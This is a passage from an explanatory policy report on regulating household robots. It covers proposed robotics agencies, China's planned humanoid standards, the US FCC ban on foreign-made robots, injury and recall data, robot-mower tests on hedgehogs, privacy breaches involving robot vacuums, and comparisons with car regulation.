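### A federal robotics commission

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the best-known American proposal in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a 2014 Brookings Institution paper. He argued that robots raise similar problems wherever people use them, but that separate federal agencies handle cars, aircraft, medical devices and other products, and each has to find its own experts. For example, when the federal road safety agency investigated sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, it had to ask NASA engineers to help examine the electronics.

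Calo's commission would employ engineers and other specialists to advise agencies, legislators and courts. It would not write binding rules, at least at first. The CPSC might ask it how to test a robot's balance, and a judge might ask whether learned software could have caused an accident. Someone who favors relying on liability law could accept such a commission, since better technical advice would also help juries.

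Calo firmly rejects the idea that robots are just another technology for existing law to handle. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), he argued that robots combine three features that were mostly separate in earlier technologies: they can physically harm people, they can behave in useful ways that their makers did not plan, and people tend to respond to them as if they were alive. Courts have long experience of machines that injure people and some experience of software that behaves in ways its authors did not expect, but Calo expected the combination to be hard to fit into legal categories such as foreseeable harm.

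This does not commit him to stricter rules. In 2011, he proposed giving makers of open robots, which owners can reprogram and extend, some protection from lawsuits over what owners do with them. He feared that companies would otherwise sell only closed machines with a few fixed functions. Such a law would also be a targeted rule, but it would reduce the compensation that companies pay.

### Classes by power, speed and autonomy

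Another proposal is to sort robots by how much harm they could do. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, wants urgent regulation based on a robot's power, speed and level of autonomy. Fong says an out-of-control robot once stepped on his foot, which felt like "being hit with a hammer".

The barrister Albert Luk also wants dedicated legislation, preceded by an early public consultation. He worries about criminal cases as well as compensation. He compares a robot that injures someone while acting on its own to dangerous driving without a driver, because prosecutors would struggle to decide whom to charge. If someone controls the robot anonymously from another country, the police may never find them.

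Nicholas Chan, who represents the legal profession in Hong Kong's legislature, warns against over-regulation. He accepts, however, that the operator, the programmer or the manufacturer could be responsible for an accident, and that suing a company abroad is difficult. The government says that Hong Kong has no specific robot law and that existing rules for each sector apply.

The EU already uses something like Fong's approach for drones. One of its classes covers drones that either weigh less than 900 grams or would transfer less than 80 joules to a person's head in a crash. A legislator could set similar thresholds for ground robots, with few duties for the weakest machines and independent testing for the strongest. These thresholds would cover new designs that the rule doesn't name.

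But kinetic energy alone can understate how dangerous a robot is. A 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.2 joules, and a 15 kg mower moving at 0.5 metres per second has about 2 joules, roughly as much as a paperback that has fallen off a table. NEO has 29 joules at a walk. The mower's figure is low because it leaves out the blades. A workable system would also have to account for blades, heat and anything dangerous that a robot can pick up.

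Autonomy is even harder to measure, and it can change after the sale. A software update could move a humanoid into a stricter class after thousands of people had already bought one. Legislators would have to decide whether to make the company retest the robot or withhold the update, or to put every robot of that size in the strictest class from the start.

### China's nine planned standards

China has gone further than these proposals. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans to write nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethical design, one on electrical safety and one on mechanical safety (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, for the state news agency Xinhua). The public can comment from 3 to 9 December.

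None of the nine is in force. The consultation is about whether to start these projects and what they should cover. The ministry must still settle the detailed requirements, and Zhou and Zhang mention no date for finishing them. Once a mandatory national standard takes effect, Chinese law bans companies from making, importing or selling products that do not meet it.

The ministry says the ethics standard is needed because humanoids are quickly entering homes, elder care and childcare, where they work very close to people, and the industry has no binding ethical rules. The standard would cover robots from research and production to recycling. Its main provisions concern data and emotional attachment.

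| Subject | What the planned ethics standard would require |
|---|---|
| Identity | The robot keeps reminding people that it is a robot for as long as it is on |
| Emotional attachment | No encouraging users to depend on it emotionally; limits on excessive companionship; one action turns off its emotional mode |
| Physical intimacy | The user must confirm before any intimate contact |
| Privacy | Informed consent to data use, and automatic protection in private situations |
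| Stored data | Encryption for biometric data such as faceprints, deletion within set times, and permanent erasure when the owner scraps the robot |
| Tracing | Every robot has a unique code that nobody can alter |

Several of these provisions address harm that product liability mostly does not cover. For example, a robot that turns its camera off in the bathroom cannot film a guest there. The unique code could also help an injured person identify the maker of a second-hand robot. But "excessive" companionship will be hard to define, especially for a lonely owner who bought the robot for company.

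The ethics standard has attracted most of the attention, but the mechanical standard probably matters more to someone standing next to the robot. The ministry has not yet published its detailed requirements, so it is unclear whether the standard will address falls, grip strength and children, or mostly require what careful manufacturers already do.

Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech, three of the largest humanoid makers, have helped with the ethics standard, according to *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), which cites CNN. The site also quotes an official's estimate that China built more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly twice Counterpoint's count of worldwide shipments in the same months. The official and Counterpoint may define a humanoid differently, and some finished robots may not have left the factory.

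The nine standards belong to a much larger programme. In April 2025, China approved work on its first national standards for humanoid robots, in areas such as perception, planning and motion control (Beijing Municipal Government, *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development*, 2025). In July 2026, the industry ministry proposed industry standards for humanoids in electrical substations and appliance factories. Wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points in a substation, according to Tang's *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

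In August, the ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies promoting and using them. The plan covers terminology, interfaces between parts, ways to grade a robot's abilities, factory performance, safety and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Comments closed on 23 September. Much of this is industrial policy, such as a common connector for robot hands, which lowers costs and helps Chinese suppliers but doesn't make robots safer in the home.

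China's science ministry issued separate ethics guidelines for robot research and development on 30 November. They call for easily recognisable markers that identify robots as robots, and for people to be able to interrupt a robot or take control of it. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) adds that developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation. The guidelines cover intelligent robots in general, whereas the nine planned standards cover only humanoids.

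### The American ban on new foreign robots

The most important American rule written for robots so far concerns where they are made. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, a register of equipment that the government considers a national security risk. Products on the list cannot get the FCC authorisation that most electronic products need before they can be imported or sold in the US.

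National security agencies, not the FCC, made this judgement. A 2019 law requires the FCC to list equipment when those agencies find an unacceptable risk. The FCC's (2026) notice quotes their two reasons: the US might come to depend on foreign suppliers, and attackers could use networked robots to spy on Americans or take control of the machines. Security flaws in robots already on sale give the second reason some support.

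Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) sets out the definition, which has four parts. An advanced robotic device is a mobile machine that:

- can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground;
- operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, in response to commands, sensor data or both;
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station; and
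- has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, movement, data collection or remote operation.

The definition excludes connected cars, drones, rail vehicles, underwater vehicles, medical devices and robots fixed in one place.

The FCC's announcement emphasised humanoids and four-legged robots, but the definition also fits most robot vacuums. The agency soon confirmed that vacuums count, as Schenck (2026) reported in *The FCC's foreign robot ban declares war on robotic vacuum cleaners*. TechRadar's *First drones, now robot vacuums* suggests that the confirmation may have surprised manufacturers. Robot mowers count too. A light vacuum can exceed the weight limit because the weight of its stationary dock is included.

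The ban applies to new models. Shops can keep selling robots that the FCC authorised before 28 July, and owners can keep using them, according to the agency's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A waiver from the FCC (2026) allows software updates for those models until at least 1 January 2029, provided the updates fix security flaws or keep the robots working.

The ban depends on where a company makes the robot, so it applies equally to an American brand with a factory in Vietnam and a Chinese brand. Even so, Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes the ban as widely understood to be aimed at China.

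A company can apply to the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for conditional approval. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the applicant must describe its ownership and management, list every component with its country of origin, and commit to a schedule for moving production to the US. The company must then report its progress every quarter.

The definition had not changed by late August, but the FCC has since filled in some of the details:

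| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 August | New guidance confirms that automated warehouse vehicles may count, even if they follow fixed paths |
| 9 September | First conditional approvals for robots, covering four Husqvarna models |
| October | First waiver for hardware changes to a robot already authorised |
| By 31 October | Thirteen robotics companies have exemptions |

The FCC (2026) calls the Husqvarna machines "robotic platforms" and gives their approvals no end date. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) points out that they are lawn mowers, and the approvals do not cover Husqvarna's other models. The American start-up Matic is the only robot vacuum maker among the 13 exempt companies, according to Schock's *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (2026). Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs are not exempt. The October waiver, described in the law firm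 Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), went to Intel for factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

Neither the ban nor its application process tests whether a robot might injure someone. The Department of War decided that Husqvarna's mowers posed no unacceptable security risk, but the application requirements that Cooley lists don't cover how quickly the blades stop. Foreign humanoids need special permission even if they never fall, but American ones don't, even if they topple onto children. The 4.4-pound threshold determines which robots the ban covers and is not a safety test.

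The ban reduces one physical danger, that an attacker might take over a robot and use it to hurt somebody, but only to the extent that the country of manufacture predicts weak security. For example, a robot built in Ohio with a shared default password is easier to attack than a well-protected one from Shenzhen.

Restrictions on hardware changes could even hinder improvements to physical safety. Cooley says that companies may ask for waivers to change the hardware of authorised robots, but that the changes should not improve performance or alter what the device does. A foreign maker that wants to add a contact sensor to its current mower might therefore have trouble getting permission.

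### Rules written too early

Opponents of targeted rules say that regulators do not yet know what a household humanoid will look like. A rule written in 2026 might rely on assumptions about legs, batteries or remote operators that become as outdated as the handle in the 1979 mower standard, and the CPSC would be slow to change it. Companies might also stop looking for better methods once they had complied with the official one.

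The best reply is to regulate the result and leave the method to the manufacturer. A limit on how hard a robot may press against a child can apply to machines with legs or wheels, and adapts to new designs more easily than a requirement for a particular sensor. Legislators can also make a rule expire after, say, five years unless a regulator renews it. China's August plan includes "dynamic updates" among its principles, though setting a timetable for revising 100 standards would be harder than announcing the principle.

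A rule based on results works only if somebody knows which ones to measure. Engineers can measure how much force a robot exerts and whether it falls, but nobody has a good general test for whether it will recognise a pan of hot oil as dangerous. A sensible first rule would therefore be short and leave many household accidents to liability law.

Waiting also makes rules harder to adopt. Once companies have sold hundreds of thousands of robots and built factories around one design, they have more to lose from a new requirement and more money to spend on opposing it. Table saw manufacturers were in that position for the 22 years that the CPSC considered requiring a finger-saving brake.

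### Definitions that cover the wrong machines

A targeted rule needs a definition, and every definition so far produces odd results. The August plan defines humanoids as AI-driven machines with human-like forms and abilities that can perform complex tasks autonomously. The assumptions behind the table are that China's nine standards will use the same definition, and that each robot is made abroad and has a network connection.

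| Machine | China's planned standards | US ban | Classes by power, speed and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | No | Yes | Lowest class |
| Robot mower | No | Yes | Low, unless the classes count blades |
| Household humanoid | Yes | Yes | High |
| Large four-legged robot | No | Yes | High |
| Two-armed robot on a wheeled base | Unclear | Yes | Probably high |
| Robot arm fixed to a kitchen counter | No | No | Depends on its strength and speed |

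Human shape is a poor criterion for mechanical safety rules. A heavy four-legged robot can knock over a child as easily as a humanoid can, but China's standards would not cover it. The criterion does make sense for the rules on emotional attachment, since people may well be more likely to confide in a machine with a face.

The American definition has the opposite problem. In *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* (Koetsier, 2026), Samuel Reeves, who runs the robot safety company FORT Robotics, calls the ban too broad and says it needlessly hurts allies. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* raises the possibility that the government included vacuums by accident. The FCC has since confirmed that the ban covers them. Including vacuums makes sense for a rule about spying, because one with a camera can map and film a home, but the same definition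 would be far too broad for a rule about crushing injuries.

Supporters of targeted rules can reply that each rule should define the robots it covers by the hazard they pose. A privacy rule could cover any robot with a camera, and a rule about falls could cover any heavy machine that needs power to stay upright. This would produce several short rules, each applying to many kinds of robot. If taken far enough, this approach becomes general law, which already regulates electric shock in both toasters and humanoid robots.

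### Who gains from the rules

Established companies often benefit from safety rules. If a set of tests costs $500,000, a company that sells 10,000 robots pays $50 for each, while a start-up that sells 200 pays $2,500. Large companies also have staff to sit on committees, where they can argue for tests that their own robots already pass. Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech have an obvious interest in the standards they are helping to prepare, as SawStop did when it asked the CPSC to require a brake like its own.

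The American ban gives domestic companies an even clearer advantage. The FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026) collects praise for the ban from politicians, research groups and industry, including the American robot makers Boston Dynamics and Standard Bots. Evan Beard, who runs Standard Bots, welcomed it partly because it would stop subsidised foreign robots from dominating the market. That may justify a trade policy, but it is unrelated to whether a robot is safe to have at home.

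Buyers may pay for that advantage. Koetsier cites research by the robot software company OpenMind suggesting that prices could triple, so a $50,000 robot would cost $150,000. He also cites an IDC forecast that the ban could reduce the number of humanoids sold in the US by 41% in 2027 and 58% in 2030. Conditional approvals could soften the effect. There is some evidence from drones that such bans reduce imports. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the US fell by 60% to 70% in a year after the FCC listed the manufacturer DJI.

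Supporters of the ban answer that the risk justifies the cost. Gavin Kenneally, who runs the American robot maker Ghost Robotics, told Koetsier that there is already spyware on Chinese robots in the US. His company competes with Chinese ones, so his claim should be checked, though not dismissed. Brad Porter of the robotics company Cobot supports the ban as a first step but warns that "protection and leadership are different things".

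For physical safety rules, the reply to the incumbents objection is that excluding manufacturers would not help much. They know how their robots fail, and they already dominate the committees that write voluntary standards. Table saw manufacturers' votes helped keep a safety device out of the voluntary standard for saws. A public regulator can at least publish the evidence, hear from doctors and parents, and overrule the industry. It can also charge small companies lower fees or fund a shared testing laboratory, as long as those companies' robots have to pass the same tests.

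## How much harm home robots have done so far

Opponents of targeted rules want evidence of injuries first, and so far there is little. The best-documented harms from home robots are privacy violations and injuries to hedgehogs from robotic lawnmowers. But official injury statistics barely distinguish robots from other products, so the small number of known accidents may mean either that few happened or that they weren't counted.

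### How the emergency-room figures work

American injury figures mostly come from the CPSC's National Electronic Injury Surveillance System. Staff at a nationally representative sample of about 100 hospitals read emergency department records and note which consumer products each injury involved. Each case is weighted to stand for many others, so one chainsaw cut at a hospital with a weight of 50 adds 50 injuries to the national estimate. The system doesn't assign blame, so a person who trips over a vacuum cleaner counts the same as one whose vacuum catches fire.

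Estimates of this kind put chainsaw injuries at roughly 23,000 a year and table saw blade injuries at about 30,000. Lawn mowers of all kinds injure about 10,000 American children a year, and 5% of those cases involve amputations, according to *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries*. Including adults, mowers injure around 80,000 people a year. Ordinary vacuums account for thousands more injuries, many of them probably falls and strains.

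No comparable figure exists for robots. Someone who trips over a robot vacuum will normally be counted under vacuum cleaners, along with people who tripped over a cord, and humanoid robots have no obvious category. Each record includes a short description of the accident, so a researcher can search for the word "robot" or a brand name, but the search will miss any case where the patient didn't mention the robot or nobody wrote it down.

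The sample is also too small to measure rare accidents. The CPSC treats an estimate as unreliable if it is below 1,200 or rests on fewer than 20 cases. If humanoid robots injured 500 Americans a year and each case in the sample represented 50 nationwide, the sample would include about ten cases.

### Recalls and battery fires

Recall notices identify the product involved. CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (April 2026) covered about 5,000 pool-cleaning robots, after ten reports of overheating or fire.

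Aiper, another maker of pool robots, recalled one model and then recalled the model it had offered as a replacement. After 17 reports of overheating, including one minor burn to a fingertip, it offered owners of the first model a free Seagull Pro, according to CPSC's *Aiper Elite Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled*. The Seagull Pro had the same kind of fault. CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* lists 19 reports of melting, smoke or fire during charging. Five of these incidents damaged property, but nobody reported an injury.

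Robot mowers have had similar problems. CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* (2022) covered about 1,400 machines with batteries that could overheat. CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023) covered about 2,700 docks that could short-circuit when damp.

These faults have little to do with being a robot. CPSC's *BISSELL Recalls Multi Reach Hand and Floor Vacuum Cleaners* lists 17 reports of smoke and a burning smell, six battery fires and two minor burns from an ordinary vacuum. A law about autonomous movement would not have prevented any of these fires, but a good battery standard might have prevented most of them.

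An older recall did concern how a robot worked. The blades of the LawnBott, an early robot mower, kept turning when someone lifted it, and a foot could fit under the side. CPSC (2008) announced a repair for about 530 machines after one person got minor cuts. The voluntary standard for robot mowers now requires the blades to stop when someone lifts the machine.

Robot vacuums are far more common than any of these machines but rarely appear in recall notices. The Guardian reported an unusual injury in South Korea in 2015, when paramedics had to free a woman whose robot vacuum had sucked up her hair while she slept on the floor.

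### Robot mowers and hedgehogs

The most careful experiments on harm from a home robot tested robot mowers on dead hedgehogs. Hedgehog carers had begun to suspect that the mowers were causing the cuts they treated. European hedgehogs are in decline, and they are active at night, when some owners leave their mowers running.

Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 models of robotic mower on 70 hedgehogs that had died at Danish rescue centres. They sorted the bodies into four weight classes and placed each in three positions, two on its side and one upright facing the mower. The mower usually started three metres away so that its blades were at full speed when it reached the hedgehog. They tested each model 12 times, for a total of 216 tests.

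All the robotic mowers tested had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, even those with cameras or ultrasonic sensors, and none detected the youngest animals, which weighed under 200 grams. Some models always turned away after nudging a hedgehog, but others drove over it and caused injuries ranging from small punctures to disembowelment. Pivoting blades, which fold back when they hit something harder than grass, did much less damage than fixed blades.

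In 2023 the group repeated the work with 19 models and six positions (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*). Again, some models cut the animals and others did not. One mower turned away without contact, but failed to when they repeated the test. Newer models generally did less harm. This time no technical feature reliably predicted which mowers would cause injuries, but only two of the 19 had fixed blades, so the group was unlikely to detect any effect of blade type.

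Most of the 2023 tests took place at the headquarters of Husqvarna, which sells robot mowers, and only Husqvarna and STIHL agreed to supply machines. That is a reason for some caution, but the researchers filmed the tests and published the full results, which were not especially favorable to the industry. A bigger weakness is that each model was tested only about ten times, while the researchers calculated that it takes about 50 tests to measure a model's risk with confidence.

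They therefore proposed a standard test with two sizes of dummy hedgehog and 60 runs for each. A mower would fail if it cut a dummy even once. They hope to add the test to the European safety standard and to introduce a label for mowers that pass.

It is harder to establish whether robot mowers are injuring many live hedgehogs. For *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany*, Berger (2023) collected 370 cases of cut injuries over 16 months from 71 people, mostly hedgehog carers, through a Facebook group. At least 47% of the animals died or had to be put down. Berger found no drop in fresh cuts on Sundays, when Germany bans trimmers and other noisy powered garden tools but allows quiet robot mowers. Berger thinks this points to robots, because there should have been fewer fresh cuts on Sundays if trimmers were mainly responsible.

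The test is clever but weak. Only 121 of the hedgehogs had fresh wounds, the differences between days could be due to chance, and people are more likely to find an injured animal at the weekend. Carers also reported the cases voluntarily, so the data can't be used to estimate a national total.

Even so, the experiments show that a mower with working safety sensors can still cut something small and low. The sensors respond to lifting, tilting or a firm collision, and a young hedgehog may cause none of these. A toddler's hand resting on the grass is no taller than a young hedgehog, which is a good reason to test mowers with a dummy hand, though it isn't evidence that any child has been hurt. Liability law also gives makers little reason to protect hedgehogs, because wild hedgehogs have no owner who could sue over their injuries.

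### Humanoids and robot dogs in public

Almost all the known incidents with humanoids happened at shows and promotions. A video that spread in June 2026 shows a Unitree G1 kicking a small boy in the stomach at an event in Xinjiang, in western China. The boy doubled over but was not seriously injured, according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). The G1 weighs about 70 lb, slightly more than NEO.

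*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), a report for The Asia Business Daily, describes two other cases. A dancing G1 had injured a child with its arm at a festival in Shanxi that March, and a robot at a sports competition had left its track and hit a spectator. Lim puts the force of the G1's kick at about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object. Prada gives a similar number, over 100 newton metres, for a different quantity, the twisting force of the robot's joints. One figure may be a garbled version of the other, and neither measures how hard the robot hit the boy.

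The engineers reportedly described the robot as working "as intended". It performed a programmed kick, and the boy had moved too close. A maker that counted only failed movements would leave this incident out.

Robots can also cause trouble without touching anyone. In Macau in March 2026, a woman looking at her phone noticed a G1 humanoid close behind her and was so alarmed that she went to hospital. Audacy reported that the robot had not touched her and that she was later discharged. Police reminded the operator to avoid causing "danger or alarm" to passers-by, according to CBS News. In Hong Kong, The Standard reported, a cyclist nearly collided with another bicycle after braking to stare at a man walking a robot dog.

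These cases are weak evidence of the rate of accidents in homes. Most household robots will not perform spinning kicks, but they may also lack the trained operator who is usually nearby at a show. Children walk up to robots in both settings, and a robot following a fixed routine may not detect them.

### Cameras and microphones in the home

Privacy harm is easier to demonstrate. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported on images that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum had taken in people's homes in 2020. One showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, whose contract workers label pictures used to train software, and some of those workers shared them in online groups.

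The magazine obtained 15 of the images, but the number of homes they came from is not public. iRobot said the images came from development robots it never sold, that the testers had agreed to the recording, and that it was ending its relationship with the supplier responsible. Some testers later told the magazine they felt misled. No hacker was involved, so better security on the robots would not have prevented this.

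In May 2024, attackers took control of several Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in the United States, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that October. They used one in Minnesota to shout racist abuse at a family and one in Los Angeles to chase a dog. They could also use the robots' cameras. ABC traced only a handful of cases, and the total is unknown. Ecovacs said it had blocked the source of the attack, and it promised a security update for November. Researchers had tried to warn the company about security problems months before the attacks.

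By far the largest known exposure came in early 2026, when Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer who wanted to drive a new DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller, accidentally gained access to nearly 7,000 of them in 24 countries. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, reports that he could have watched live video, listened through the microphones and seen the homes' floor plans. Azdoufal reported the problem and says he did not misuse the access.

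According to DJI, the company found the fault in a routine review in late January, and two outside researchers later reported it too (DroneDJ, 2026). DroneXL (2026) reports that thousands of vacuums were still exposed when a DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the fault was fixed, because the first repair had not reached all of the company's systems. Azdoufal said that at least two other weaknesses remained. DJI has since announced a setting for its next model that cuts the app's internet connection and keeps photos and videos off outside servers, according to Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*.

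When US security agencies recommended the ban on new foreign robots, they cited a case from early 2026 in which somebody remotely accessed robots in "homes around the world" (Deseret News, 2026). The article doesn't name the manufacturer, but the date and the description of video, sound and maps fit the Romo. If the agencies meant the Romo case, it is good evidence that one company had poor security but much weaker evidence of foreign spying, since the only person known to have had this access was a customer who reported it.

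The 7,000 figure is the number of homes a stranger could have watched, and the number anyone did watch may be close to zero. The Ecovacs attacks are known to have reached far fewer homes but did more harm to the people in them. The public learned about all three cases from journalists, and a company whose robots nobody investigates may have similar problems.

### The lawsuit against Figure

Figure AI is an American company that is developing humanoid robots for homes and workplaces. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. His complaint accuses the company of dismissing his safety concerns in its hurry to bring a robot to market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

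Gruendel says he warned Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer that the company's robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Figure dismissed him in September 2025, days after what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints" (Newsio, 2025, reposting a CNBC article). In his legal complaint, he also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

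Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false. These accounts date from the week of the filing, before a court had considered the evidence. A verdict may not settle the safety question, because the case is about whether Figure dismissed Gruendel unlawfully, and a jury could decide that without determining how hard the robot can hit.

The claim about skulls is also less unusual than it sounds. Many household objects can fracture a skull, including a dropped cast-iron pan, and any robot strong enough to lift heavy shopping can probably exert dangerous force. How often the robot might use that force near someone's head, and what stops it, matter more. Test results and malfunction records could provide this information, and Gruendel's lawyers may obtain them for the case, but much of that material could remain confidential.

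Humanoid makers publish little about their robots' failures. 1X's head injury score for NEO measures how severe an impact is but not how often impacts happen. The public sees few of the hazard reports that companies send to the CPSC. Driverless car companies have to report crashes, but no American rule requires humanoid makers to publish how often their robots fall, drop things or bump into people.

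### A hundred mistakes a day

Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day. With a 99% success rate, it would make 100 mistakes a day. Cutting that to one a day would require a 99.99% success rate. Cutting it to one a year would require about 99.99997%, because a robot that works every day would make 3.65 million movements a year.

Errors also add up within a single chore. If loading a dishwasher takes 50 movements and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the robot finishes without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.99^50).

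Most mistakes are harmless, however, such as folding a towel badly or needing two attempts to pick up a spoon. The injury rate depends on how many mistakes hurt somebody, and nobody outside the companies has a good figure for that. The examples below assume 100 mistakes a day, or 36,500 a year.

| Share of mistakes that injure someone | Injuries per robot | Injuries a year from 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
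| 1 in 10,000 | 3 or 4 a year | 365,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in about 27 years | 3,650 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in about 2,700 years | 36 or 37 |

The first robot would be unsellable and the last would be safer than many ordinary tools, yet both have a 99% success rate, so the success rate alone is nearly useless for judging safety. A company can improve its robot's safety record without reducing the number of mistakes the robot makes, by making it move slowly near people and stopping it from carrying boiling water.

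### What few reports mean

A lack of reported injuries is more reassuring for vacuums than for humanoids, because far more vacuums are in use. If one robot vacuum in 10,000 seriously injured somebody each year, the roughly 24 million shipped in 2025 alone would cause 2,400 serious injuries a year. Lawyers and journalists would probably have noticed. They could easily have missed a similar number of bruises and stubbed toes, but such minor injuries hardly justify a new law.

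For humanoids, a record with no injuries proves little. If a machine has a yearly injury rate of *p*, the chance of no injuries in *n* robot-years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians can usually rule out only rates above 3/*n* after an injury-free record.

Counterpoint's figures imply that at most about 660 humanoids were shipped to homes and other minor uses in the first half of 2026. Even if all 660 went to homes, ran for a year and sent nobody to an emergency department, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 660, or about 45 injuries a year for every 10,000 robots. Table saw blades injure about 30 people a year for every 10,000 saws, so a first year without injuries would not show that household humanoids are safer than table saws.

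At that rate, 100,000 humanoids would injure about 450 people a year, still too few for the CPSC's hospital sample to measure reliably. Humanoids could therefore become fairly common before official statistics showed a problem. But the calculation isn't evidence that they are dangerous, since the true rate could also be close to zero.

Other collections of incidents don't fill the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from news reports. Its entry on the Romo, *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), has an AI-written summary. The monitor is useful for finding cases, but news outlets are far more likely to report on a robot that kicks a child on video than one that bruises its owner in a hallway.

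To produce better figures, researchers would need to count the robots in use and the hours they work, as well as the injuries they cause. The CPSC could start by giving robot vacuums, robot mowers and humanoids their own categories in the hospital data. Researchers would also need to compare each robot with what it replaces. A robot mower that occasionally cuts a foot might still reduce injuries if it replaces a mower that somebody has to push or ride. To measure harm to privacy, companies would have to disclose how many homes an intruder entered, as well as how many were exposed.

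For humanoids, the most useful evidence is probably already in the makers' records, which may include falls, unexpected contact with people and times a remote operator had to take over. These incidents happen far more often than injuries, so they would reveal a dangerous design sooner. To show from injury records alone that a humanoid hurts fewer than one person a year for every 10,000 robots, a maker would need about 30,000 of them to work in homes for a year without injuring anyone.

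## How home robots compare with cars and weapons

Good injury data on household humanoids are years away, so people on both sides argue by comparison. Cars and weapons have their own rules, and supporters of targeted rules think a strong machine that moves by itself should too. Defenders of general law would apply the same law to it as to a dishwasher. Car law and weapons law differ a good deal from each other and from what many people imagine. For example, US regulators do not approve a new car model before it goes on sale, and a weapon's manufacturer can be harder to sue than a toaster's.

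### How the law treats cars

Americans had been driving for about seventy years when Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. Crashes were killing about 50,000 of them a year by then, so the hazard was already clear. The act lets a federal agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), write mandatory standards for new vehicles. Each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and set requirements in objective terms, such as a maximum stopping distance.

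The maker then certifies its own cars. NHTSA buys and tests some of them and can order a recall if they fail. The CPSC's rule for walk-behind mowers has a similar form. But car standards cover nearly the whole machine, and NHTSA, unlike the CPSC, does not have to defer to an adequate voluntary standard.

Under the EU's type approval system, a national authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. A technical service tests the model, and approval in one member state is valid in all of them. The authority also checks that the factory keeps building the car it approved. Type approval catches mistakes earlier than self-certification, but it suits products that stay the same, because a carmaker may have to go back to the authority before changing an approved feature through a software update.

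Other rules concern the driver. Drivers must pass a test of skill and eyesight to get a licence, which the state can take away. Nearly every US state also requires them to carry insurance, because most drivers could not afford to compensate someone they seriously injured. EU law requires cover of at least €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per victim for personal injury.

The EU's motor insurance law defines a vehicle partly by weight and speed. One test is a net weight above 25 kg combined with a top speed above 14 km/h. The drafters wanted to leave out electric bicycles and small scooters, but NEO, a household robot, exceeds both limits because it weighs 30 kg and can run at about 22 km/h. Its owner probably doesn't need motor insurance, since the law covers only machines in use as a means of transport and NEO is used for chores such as carrying laundry.

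Car law also produces far more information than consumer product law. Police officers record crashes, and NHTSA keeps a census of the fatal ones. Carmakers send the agency regular reports of deaths, injuries and warranty claims, a duty Congress added in 2000 after Firestone tyres failed on Ford Explorers. A maker that decides its cars have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair them free. In 2025, NHTSA could seek penalties of up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, eight times the CPSC's cap.

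Most car regulation could apply to home robots, except driver licensing, because a home robot has no driver. Driverless cars don't have one either, so they are a better comparison than ordinary cars.

### California bars Waymo from its freeways

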